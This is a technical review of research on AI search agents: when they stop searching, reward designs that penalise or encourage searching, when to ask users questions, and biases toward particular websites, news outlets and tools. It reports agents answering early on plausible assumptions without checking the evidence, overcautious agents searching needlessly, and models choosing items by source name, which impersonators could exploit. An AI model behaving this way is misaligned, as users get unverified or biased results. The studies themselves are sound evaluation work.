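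The trained agents were right 8.4% of the time when they answered early, with poor evidence, and 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence. Shao and colleagues had removed questions that the agents could answer correctly without searching, so the agents were unlikely to succeed from memory alone. The true rate of early answers may be higher than measured, because the judge compared each set of results with the query that produced it rather than with the full question. Results that answered only the first part of a longer question could therefore count as sufficient.

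In SeekBench, agents with poor search results reached good evidence fastest when they refined their query or asked a follow-up question, while repeating the same query barely helped.

### Learning which fact was decisive

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model when to stop gathering information. Their main task was medical diagnosis. A model with 3 billion parameters read a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient, one question and answer at a time, and decided after each whether to continue. When it stopped, a second model made a diagnosis from the conversation up to that point.

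The training examples came in pairs of conversations that differed only in the last exchange. In the conversation labeled "stop", that exchange raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%. In the one labeled "continue", the researchers replaced it with a less informative exchange, so that the chance was below 30%. Because both conversations were equally long, the model could not learn to tell them apart by counting questions.

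Without training, the model rarely stopped, whatever it had read. After ordinary training on single examples, it became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. After training on the pairs, it became much more likely to stop when it received the decisive answer. These patterns come from three example conversations, but a larger test supports them. On 102 conversations, half with the decisive exchange and half without, the untrained model made the right choice 56.7% of the time and the model trained on pairs 84.9%.

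The full method also taught the model to write out its reasons before deciding, which lowered this score to 66.3%. Liu, Qu and colleagues argue that the reasons help the model generalize, but their main evidence is a test on about 30 conversations. The full method still did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions on skin conditions, which the training had not covered, but by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the one with ordinary training both did worse than that rule.

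### Early stopping in newer research agents

Stronger models also stop too soon on longer tasks. Liu, Silva and colleagues gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a software project and either a change to its code or a report of missing documentation. The agents had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and, if so, write it. In 33.1% of 1,267 audited submissions, the agent had not inspected the decisive evidence and had relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, the agent had stopped looking once it found one plausible page to edit, and left other affected pages out of date. These causes are judgments based on the agents' records, not experimental results. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells documentation agents.

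The audit found no clear link between these failures and how long an agent worked. The agents put hardly any more effort into difficult tasks than easy ones. An agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time drafting and polishing, so a long run doesn't prove that the search was thorough. Some agents looked for existing documentation of a feature, found none, and wrongly concluded that the project had left it out on purpose, when their task was to fix that gap.

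In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) saw a GPT-5.5 agent do something similar while improving a scientific model of wildfires. The agent tended to settle on the first explanation it could defend and write its report. They added an outside program that could reopen the work after the agent declared it finished. In one run, the program forced another round of search but the agent kept its original model, so stopping early would not have changed the answer. The evidence covers only a few runs.

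A different remedy is to decide in advance what information would be enough. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce that, before each step of its research, lists the information it needs. To describe a customer's organization, for example, it might need the relevant teams, the key roles, who reports to whom and who makes the decisions. The agent continues until it has met these requirements. On ten sales research tasks using only public sources, 64.6% of the answers in the system's reports were highly actionable, compared with 51.9% for the same model, GPT-5.1, with an ordinary search tool. The system also plans the work and divides it among several agents, so the stopping conditions account for only part of that difference.

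### Both errors in one agent

An agent with fixed stopping conditions will never have a reason to stop if those conditions require a fact that no available source contains. So it also needs a rule for giving up, like the one Zhang and colleagues enforced.

An agent whose stopping point depends on something other than the evidence can stop too soon on one question and too late on another. For example, an agent that always reads three results before answering reads two unnecessary ones if the first settles the question, and misses the answer if only the fourth contains it.

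Search-R1 can either stop too early or keep searching too long when a source is broken. Zhang and colleagues found that it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and ran out of actions on 45%. On SeekBench, it had the lowest rate of overconfident answers of any agent and the highest rate of overcaution.

Making an agent stop earlier in every situation reduces the error of persisting with a broken source but increases the error of giving up on one that would have recovered. When Zhang and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-32B, it answered 97% of questions when the source was broken, up from 11%. But when the source would have recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of questions, up from 2%. Its average success over four conditions rose from 46.4% to 54.0%. With the limit on actions already stated,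 reasoning instead lowered average success from 57.6% to 52.5%, because the stated limit was already enough to get the model to answer, and reasoning made it answer too early.

### Scoring a whole search policy

To compare ways of searching, researchers need a common description of them. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, reduce a search to two actions. An agent can "select", which means reading the next document in a list it already has, or "spawn", which means creating a new list, usually with a new query, and reading its first document. A policy is any rule for choosing between them, and its score is

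score = Σ w(t) × r(t)

Here r(t) is the reward from the document read at step t, and w(t) is the weight given to that reward. When the goal is to count the relevant documents a policy finds within a budget, w is 1 up to the last permitted step and 0 afterwards. For the homeowner's question, the first document with the current grant amount would earn a reward of 1, later ones would earn nothing, and w would fall with time so that finding the amount early scores more.

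In the earlier example, where successive results yield 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 facts, an agent with four steps scores 10 by reading one list to the end, 16 by reading two results from each of two lists, and 20 by sending a new query every time. New queries score highest because Huo and colleagues count only the documents read and treat the resources used by a query as negligible. The marginal value theorem likewise implies that a forager with no travel time should leave after the first result. If each search used significant resources, the score would need to account for them.

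Huo and colleagues tested four policies for reading search results, using four search methods and a standard collection of test queries. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each document was relevant, and GPT-5 wrote the new queries. The simplest policy read a single list of results from the top. The second wrote several queries at the start, stayed with a list while it produced relevant documents, and moved to the next list after an irrelevant one. The third wrote a new query once the current list had produced five irrelevant documents, and never returned to earlier lists. The fourth did the same until it reached a fixed number of queries, then returned to the unread documents in the earlier lists.

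In a comparison where every policy stopped after a set number of irrelevant documents in a row (20, 30 or 50), the policy that wrote its queries at the start found the largest number of relevant documents with every search method. The policy that read a single list was the least efficient, and the other two were in between. This suggests that leaving a list quickly helps when the agent can return to it later, although the policies also differed in how they wrote their queries. The choice of search method affected the results as much as the choice of policy.

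The framework doesn't yet include the decision to stop. In their main comparison, Huo and colleagues let each policy read as many documents as were known to be relevant to the query, a number no agent could know in advance. A real agent could follow the rule of stopping after a set number of irrelevant documents in a row, but this rule let some policies read more than others. Each relevant document reset the count, and the policy that moved between lists kept finding relevant documents, so it read more before stopping.

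## Making agents weigh the cost of searching

An agent needs probabilities, payoffs and the cost of searching to apply the value-of-information formula, but a user's request rarely contains any of them. Some researchers put these numbers into the prompt. Others train the model with rewards that depend on how it searches, or have an outside program decide whether to search.

### Stating the odds and the price

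*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) first tests whether a small model can calculate whether to search further once it has the numbers it needs. The test is a game based on Weitzman's boxes, in which one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The player can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one first, but every check multiplies the prize by a discount factor γ. The best policy is to guess once some box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. If the probabilities are 4%, 68% and 28% and γ is 0.2, the player should guess the second box immediately. That guess is worth 0.68 on average, while checking even one box first would reduce the prize to 0.2.

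Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94 of 100 games when the prompt included the probabilities and step-by-step reasoning was on. With reasoning off, it did so in 20, and in the game just described it checked the first two boxes and then guessed the third, by which time the prize was worth 0.04. With reasoning on but no probabilities in the prompt, it followed the best policy in only 23 games, though no player could reliably follow a policy that depends on numbers it doesn't have.

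The next test was closer to real searching. The model could answer a question about an obscure fact from memory, or retrieve documents once and then answer. A correct answer scored 1 from memory and γ after retrieval, so the model should retrieve when

γ × p(right after retrieving) ≥ p(right from memory)

To estimate the chance of being right from memory, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, then used practice questions to convert each stated level of confidence into the share of answers at that level that were correct. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. They also used practice questions to measure the chance of being right after retrieving, but applied one figure to all questions. They drew γ at random between 0.10 and 0.65 for each of 1,000 test questions.

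| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Reasoning accounts for most of the improvement, and the probabilities added only 0.010. By an added calculation, a rule that retrieved whenever γ was above 0.39, regardless of the question, would have scored about 0.26. Both reasoning versions scored higher, so they could tell to some extent which questions needed a search. However, the test penalized searching very heavily. Even at the mildest discount, a correct answer lost 35% of its value if the model had looked it up, and few homeowners would think a few seconds' wait made a correct grant figure worth a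 third less.

In a third test, the agent had to write a program to read a data file without knowing the file's format. It could test one formatting feature at a time, or run the program and see whether it worked. A small predictor used the filename to estimate the probability of each format, and its guesses were right about 67% of the time. Giving the agent these probabilities raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.259 without the probabilities and 0.268 with them. The agent trained without probabilities always tested the format before running any code, even when the penalty for running code was small. The agent trained with them adjusted to the penalty, and its lead was statistically clear at the two settings where the penalty for running code was smallest relative to that for testing.

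### Whether a question is worth the interruption

Dong and colleagues use the formula to decide which questions an agent should ask the user. The designer sets the payoffs and the cost of each question, and the model supplies the probabilities. The agent keeps asking the most valuable question until none is worth its cost.

They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals (worth 1 point), diagnose one of 15 diseases from a real doctor-patient conversation (worth 10), predict which of three flights a traveller would choose, or buy a product from an incomplete description. The table shows Gemini's results on the animal and diagnosis tasks combined. Each score appears to be a total over about 11 games.

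| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best rival | Rival policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Ask five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Ask until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Ask nothing |

Dong and colleagues gave the rival methods an advantage by trying nine settings for them and using the best one at each cost. Their own method, without such tuning, matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions across all the tasks.

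Unless the negative score in the last row is due to chance, Gemini overestimated how much its questions would help. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should do no worse than one that never asks.

The method also looks only one question ahead, which can cause the opposite error. If all 100 animals are equally likely and a correct guess earns one point, a yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so it adds 0.01 points on average. If each question deducts 0.05 points, an agent using an exact one-step calculation would never ask one, although seven questions could identify the animal and earn the full point for a total deduction of 0.35.

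### Several agents and one person

When several agents work for the same person, one agent's question can also delay answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one fact, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do other work. It can also send the person a question, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is free only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

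Suppose the records contain the fact with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance falls from 30% at the start to 4% after four failures and 2% after five. An agent that has already asked, and has no other work left, should keep searching while the person is busy as long as

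q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's time spent answering, w the cost of each period of delay, and a the chance that the person is free in a given period. If c = 0.1, η = w = 1 and a = 0.5, the agent should stop searching after five failures. It should ask the person at once if the cost of notifying them is 1.5 or less, and after three failed searches if that cost is 8.

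An agent with other work to do can have reason to ask a question sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of work is added, even though the agent follows the best policy. So the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

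The order in which the person answers questions also matters, and adding a third task can reverse the best order for the first two. Wang and colleagues' policy works out the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then adds up how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the minimum, compared with 30.9% for always asking and 43.1% for searching once and then asking. A simpler policy that planned each task as if no other task needed the person was only 1.24% above the minimum. The difference between these two policies grew with the number of tasks, and with 48 tasks the full policy's cost was 12.1% lower than the simpler policy's.

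They also tried the policy with GPT-6.1 Sol agents choosing suppliers and a scripted person answering their questions. When the person was available in only a quarter of periods and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than the simpler one, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. The policy made every decision about when to search or ask. The agents recognized every document that settled their question and rejected every decoy, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy performs when an agent accepts a wrong record.

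### Why training can produce too much or too little searching

Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly 90% of the time from memory and 92% of the time after a search. If training rewards only correct answers, with one point for each, searching raises the average reward by 0.02, however much time or money it takes. Training therefore pushes the model to search on all such questions. The model also loses no reward by searching again after it has found the answer.

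In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward based only on its final answer. By step 50, the model searched in nearly every attempt. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence rose to about half.

One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every search, which is consistent with the formula if that amount equals the true cost of a search. But when Tang, Yang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, accuracy was lower than with the answer-only reward, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the number of searches fell sharply.

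One likely reason is that the benefit of a search depends on how well the model uses the results, which it is still learning to do. Early in training, a search might raise the chance of a correct answer only from 10% to 15%, so a penalty of 0.1 outweighs the gain. The model then stops searching and doesn't get the practice that could have let the same search raise the chance to 60%. This doesn't fully explain a collapse so late in training. A penalty on unnecessary searches may also weaken the model's general tendency to search, including on questions where it needs to.

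### A penalty that depends on what the model knows

SAAS penalizes only searches that the model seems not to need. It has the model attempt each training question several times without search and several times with it. If at least two attempts without search are correct, SAAS penalizes every search on that question. If no attempt without search is correct but at least one with search is, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest that led to a correct answer. In all other cases, it applies no penalty.

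To protect useful searches, the penalty applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer, and only once accuracy has stopped improving under the ordinary reward. The model repeats the comparison as it learns, because the share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

The table shows averages over seven sets of questions for two sizes of Qwen2.5. HiPRAG is an earlier method that rewards or penalizes individual search steps.

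| Training method | Accuracy (3B) | Searches per question (3B) | Accuracy (7B) | Searches per question (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

The reduction in searches is large and consistent, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Requiring one or three correct attempts instead of two lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.7 and 2.1 points respectively, about as much as its lead over HiPRAG. Applying the penalty from the start of training lowered accuracy to 40.9%, which supports the idea that a model must learn to use search before it learns to search less. After the full training, the 7B model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory.

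SAAS also checks what the model knows against a fixed set of answers. If the old grant amount was correct during training, the model learns not to look it up, and the reward doesn't prepare it for a later change in the amount.

### Rewarding what the agent finds along the way

An answer-only reward also treats an attempt that found most of the evidence but gave the wrong answer the same as one that found nothing. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, address this with InForage, a training method based on information foraging theory. Its reward is

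R = β^max(0, T − 2) × (answer score + α × coverage)

Coverage is the share of the required pages that the agent has retrieved, T is the number of steps, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. For example, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.9, an agent that finds three of four required pages in four steps and then answers incorrectly earns 0.12 instead of nothing. If it finds all four in four steps and answers correctly, it earns 0.97, or 0.79 if it takes six steps.

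The method requires knowing which pages each question needs, so Qian and Liu had human annotators trace the sources for an initial 500 questions. They used these examples to develop prompts for GPT-4o, which then generated 20,000 questions with recorded sources. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with InForage averaged 41.0% exactly correct answers across eight sets of questions, compared with 35.6% for Search-R1. One of the eight sets came from Qian and Liu's own collection, which they had also used for training. Without that set, the averages are 40.6% and 36.5%.

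Removing the coverage reward lowered accuracy. Removing the penalty for extra steps also lowered it, except on the paper's own web questions, which were built to need at least four pieces of information. A penalty that suits questions needing few steps may therefore be too strict for those needing many. The coverage reward also rewards the agent for retrieving a listed page even if it already knew the answer, but not for finding an equally good page that isn't listed.

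Several designs allow longer searches before penalizing them. *Harness-1* (2026) rewards useful documents found during the search as well as the final selection, and applies a very small penalty only after 20 turns. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) applies no length penalty for a number of rounds, then one that rises steadily. It also penalizes repeated queries. *SearchArt* (2026) penalizes searches that are too short or too long, with no penalty for lengths in between.

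*LexiHorizon* (2026) instead adds a bonus for each tool call, up to 30 calls, if the answer earns credit. The total bonus is at most 15% of the reward for the answer. A correct answer therefore earns more after 30 calls than after three, which encourages over-searching on easy questions but may help on tasks where agents tend to give up early.

It is hard to tell which design is best because they differ in their models, data and tools as well as their rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) criticises Search-R1 and two similar methods on these grounds, since none of them properly isolated the effect of the reward. One of the closest parallels to SAAS is *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents that search with both text and images. Its agents balanced accuracy and searching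 better when a uniform penalty was replaced with one that applied only to questions answerable without search.

### When the probabilities are wrong

An agent can apply the right formula and still search badly if its probabilities are wrong. The model that Ding and colleagues tested answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly from memory. Before they corrected its stated confidence, that confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 61.8 percentage points, so it must have averaged about 84%.

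If the agent applies the retrieval rule with 84% as its estimated chance of being right without searching, it expects 0.84 from answering at once. At γ = 0.65, the smallest search penalty in the test, retrieving is worth 0.65 × 0.578 = 0.38, so the agent doesn't search, and it earns 0.23. It wouldn't search even if there were no penalty, when searching would be worth 0.58. With the accurate estimate of 23%, the agent would search under the same rule and earn 0.38.

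Using practice questions to correct a model's confidence helps only if the real questions are similar. A model whose confident answers about established facts are usually correct may answer questions about last year's grant with the same confidence but be less often correct. The estimate of accuracy after retrieval has the same limitation, since a figure measured on reliable documents will be too high for a web that contains planted pages.

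SAAS can overestimate what the model knows, even though it doesn't use the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model attempts a question five times without search and has a 30% chance of being right each time. It has a 47% chance of getting at least two right, in which case SAAS treats the question as not needing search.

Ding and colleagues measured the effect of bad probabilities on the file-reading task. Average reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251 when they scrambled some of the predictions or replaced them with equal probabilities, and to 0.203 when the predictions were confidently wrong. Even the smaller drop left reward slightly below the 0.259 that ordinary training achieved without probabilities, though they describe the method as tolerant of errors.

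Wang and colleagues' policy was less sensitive, on average, to wrong estimates. Errors in estimating how often searches succeed or how often the person is free raised its average excess cost from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, although the worst single case reached 10.3%. The simpler policy did better when the estimate of how often the person was free was too low.

### Prompts, training and outside rules

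In the file-reading task, adding probabilities to the prompt raised the reward by 0.011, training raised it by 0.030, and the two together raised it by 0.039. Training without the probabilities produced one fixed habit, which is a problem when the right amount of searching varies. A penalty like the one in SAAS is trained into the model, so it is the same for a homeowner who is idly curious and one who is about to sign a contract. A cost stated in the prompt can change with each request, though this only helps if the model takes it into account.

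An outside program can enforce a rule whether or not the model would follow it, as one did when it removed an agent's search tools after five useless results. But the program applies the rule's threshold even where that threshold is wrong.

None of these studies compares all three approaches on the same task. Most of the evidence on training comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the strongest current models. Calibrate-Then-Act combines two of the approaches by having a separate program correct the model's confidence using its past accuracy, then letting the model decide what to do. This division of work is sensible on the evidence so far, since even a small model could do the calculation, but its own estimate of what it knew was off by more than 60 points.

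## Preferences among sources and tools

A search often returns several items that seem to fit the request equally well. Suppose the homeowner asks the agent to find a thermostat that works with a heat pump, and two listings mention heat pumps, one from a large retailer and one from a small shop. If the agent picks the retailer's thermostat because of who sells it, the agent has a source preference. Agents also choose among tools, and the companies that want an agent to use their tools usually write the descriptions it reads.

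### Comparing items of equal merit

An agent may pick one shop more often than others because its products are better or appear higher in the results, and not because the agent prefers that shop as a source. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, controlled for both factors. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. The agents searched the live web and saw up to ten results at a time, each with a title, snippet and web address. They could search again but couldn't open any page. They then selected as many results as they thought worth showing the user.

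Another language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met. It was given only the title and snippet, with source names removed, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 85–89% of requirements. The researchers then paired results in the same list that came from different sources but met the same requirements. They reran each list in every rotation, so that each result appeared once in every position, and compared the agent's choices when each of the paired results was in the same position. A result won a comparison if the agent selected it and not the other. If the agent selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie.

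A source can win often just because its rivals are weak. To allow for this, Song and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the rating systems used in chess. It gives each source a rating β, with the average source at 0, and converts the rating into a preference score:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

The three terms in the denominator are the relative chances that the source beats, loses to, or ties with the average source. The constant ν sets how common ties are. If β = 0.4 and ν = 2, the source wins 30% of comparisons, loses 20% and ties the rest, so τ is 10 percentage points. A source counts as preferred if its rating is reliably above zero, dispreferred if it is reliably below zero, and neutral otherwise.

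### Which sources agents favour

Every model preferred some sources and avoided others for products, hotels and papers alike. The table shows the lowest and highest scores, in percentage points, that any of the 12 models gave to some common sources.

| Source | Request | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Target | Products | 0 | +12 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
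| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology (an archive of language-technology papers) | Papers | +16 | +47 |
| Medium (a blogging site) | Papers | −26 | −5 |

The models largely agreed with one another. Song and colleagues examined the four most frequent sources for each type of request. For ten of these 12 sources, no model preferred the source while another avoided it. The models' preferences also differed between businesses of the same kind. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

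Some of these preferences are easy to defend. Among the 20 most frequent sources for products, the six that most of the rated models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo, none of which is mainly a shop. A Reddit thread about a blue machine-washable shirt can match a request for one, but the user can't buy the shirt there. The judging model checked only the requirements in the request, which usually didn't say that the page had to sell the item.

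The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more, counting only comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When both sources were neutral, the agent chose the item that met fewer requirements 19% of the time (the median across models and types of request). The median was 68% when that item came from a preferred source and the other from a dispreferred one, and 2% when the sources were reversed. If the source had no effect, the 68% and 2% figures would be about the same.

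Dispreferred sources affected choices more than preferred ones did. Most models passed over the better item more often when it came from a dispreferred source and the other item came from a neutral one than when it came from a neutral source and the other item came from a preferred one. The 68% figure may therefore include many cases in which an agent reasonably chose a shop's product page over a social media post.

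### Hiding and swapping the source

Items from different sources also differ in how their pages are written, so the matched comparisons don't isolate the effect of the source's name. Song and colleagues reran the same result lists on 11 of the models, first with web addresses and source names hidden and then with both restored. Restoring them raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of dispreferred ones by 5.9. Among the most frequent sources, the median scores had been +15 for preferred sources and −18 for dispreferred ones. Those medians cover a different set of sources, but the comparison suggests that much of the measured preference came from the items themselves.

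In a second experiment, agents chose between two items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source. The researchers then swapped the web addresses and left the text unchanged. All 12 models chose an item more often when it carried the preferred source's address. The difference was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers, although three of the hotel results could be due to chance. Llama-4-Maverick had the largest difference, choosing the product with the preferred shop's address 82% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the address would have done so half the time.

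These differences are larger than those in the hiding experiment partly because the agent had to choose exactly one of two similar items. In a longer list, where it could choose several, it would often have chosen both or neither.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in 12 mostly small models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories and pairs of research papers that had the same meaning but different wording, attached a different publisher's name to each version, and asked the models which was better. They did the same for products and online shops. Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences mostly ranked the sources alike. A model's answer when asked directly about two sources was often a poor predictor of its choice when their names were attached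 to content.

In the news test, the agent had to judge which story had the higher journalistic standards. The stories had the same content, so the agent had little evidence besides the publisher's reputation, which is relevant to those standards. This part of the study therefore shows that the preferences exist, but not that they are harmful.

Khan and colleagues got more worrying results with real news. For each of 3,855 events, the models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially. When the researchers swapped the names, many of the larger models chose by name, picking right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Researchers who looked only at which outlets a model recommends could mistake this reliance on names for a preference for left-leaning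 content.

### How training can create a preference

An agent may learn to favour a source because its items are usually better. In Song and colleagues' study, among the 20 most frequent sources for each model, preference scores rose with the average share of requirements that a source's items met. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. The scores come from items matched on requirements, so a source with better items doesn't automatically score higher. A model that had repeatedly seen good items from one shop might keep favouring that shop even when a rival's item was just as good.

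The researchers tested this by training three small models to choose between two products. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. The product chosen in the favoured response always met one more requirement than the other product. The products carried the names of invented shops, so the models had no preference among the shops before training. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the 5,000 training pairs.

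The models then chose between products that met the same requirements. The table shows how often they picked the product with that shop's name. It also shows the results when the researchers repeated the experiment with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

| Share of training pairs in which the shop had the better product | Invented shop chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 50% | 54–63% |
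| 50% | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| 20% | 25–29% | 18–25% |

The training never rewarded a model for choosing a particular shop. But in the 80% condition, the shop's name was a good clue to the right answer, and the models kept using it when it no longer predicted the answer. Balanced training also removed nearly all of the existing preference for Amazon, which suggests that developers who control their training data could reduce such preferences by balancing it.

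This experiment doesn't show where current models' preferences came from. Khan and colleagues tested one possible cause, how often an outlet's name appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of training text. This didn't explain the rankings, since Fox News often appeared near the phrase but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN appeared near it less often but ranked high. Two models built on the same base model but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences, so the later stages of training probably matter.

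### When a source preference is rational

A source's record is evidence about details missing from its listing. In one example from Song and colleagues, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither the Walmart snippet nor the eBay one gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart shirt, reasoning that Walmart's typical prices made it more likely to cost under $50. That is a sensible guess if the agent can't open the pages.

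In the thermostat example, such reasoning can lead the agent to choose the product whose listing confirms one requirement fewer. Suppose the homeowner needs a thermostat that works with a heat pump, connects to a phone and costs under £100. Both listings mention heat pumps, and neither gives a price. Only the small shop's listing mentions phones. The agent knows that 80% of the retailer's thermostats cost under £100, compared with half of the small shop's. The small shop's thermostat therefore has a 50% chance of meeting all three requirements. If p is the chance that the retailer's thermostat connects to a phone, and this is unrelated to its price, its chance of meeting all three is 0.8 × p. The agent should choose the retailer's thermostat if p is above 62.5%.

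The same applies to the 68% figure. The judging model saw only snippets and counted most requirements as unmet if the text didn't mention them. An item judged to meet one requirement fewer may actually have met it, with the detail given only on the full product page. Neither the agents nor the judge could check the full pages, so the experiment can't show how often users would have ended up with a worse product.

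Now suppose both listings give a price under £100. The small shop's thermostat certainly meets all three requirements, and the retailer's can at best equal it. If those are the homeowner's only concerns, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the retailer. Song and colleagues tested whether agents respond this way by adding the same suitable price to both products in a pair. The table shows how often five models chose the preferred shop's product.

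| Model | No added price | Same price added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 65% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 96% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 94% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 88% | 59% |

The preference weakened in every model, so assumptions about price were part of the cause, though a very small part for Qwen3.5-27B. An agent could still reasonably consider delivery, returns or counterfeit goods, which the listings also left out. But if the agent already has the facts on everything the user cares about, it is an error for the preference to outweigh them.

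In Khan and colleagues' tests, models sometimes used reputation sensibly. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers, and they consistently favoured journals with higher citation scores. Other choices made less sense. Some models treated an outlet that was "K years old" differently from one established in the corresponding year, although the two descriptions give the same information. Some models also preferred news sources with more followers, while others preferred those with fewer.

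Preferring some types of source to others can help an agent when their claims conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models generally ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. With that ranking, the homeowner's agent would take the grant amount from the official page rather than the installer's. The models also favoured more popular sources, though popularity is weaker evidence of accuracy than the type of source.

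An agent that relies on a source's name without verifying it can be deceived by an impersonator. In the swapping experiment, agents favored text attributed to a preferred source that had never published it. Most of the effect in the hiding experiment came from the web address, which the search engine supplies and which is harder to fake than a name in the text. But Khan and colleagues found that models tend to treat similar-looking names and addresses as the same source, and they warn that impersonators could exploit this.

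### Telling an agent to ignore the source

Instructions did little to reduce models' source preferences in two studies. Khan and colleagues told models choosing news articles not to favour any source, which had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. When Song and colleagues told agents that a product's web address had nothing to do with its price, the share choosing the preferred shop changed by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points.

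Instructions worked better when they gave agents another basis for choosing. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-Nano chose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. It picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. Telling it to focus on delivery time raised its choice of the fastest seller from 54% to 69%. Song and colleagues told their agents that the less-preferred shop was usually cheap, which lowered the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points. However, this only offsets one assumption with another, and if the shop isn't cheap, the agent has been given false information. The homeowner would be safer telling the agent which features matter and letting it open the pages.

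### Choosing among equivalent tools

When an agent needs a weather forecast, it may have several services to choose from. It sees only each service's name, description and list of accepted inputs, not how the service works. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of five services that do the same job, such as forecasting or translation. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five could handle. Seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, chose among the services.

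The researchers measured how far the choices were from an even split:

δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

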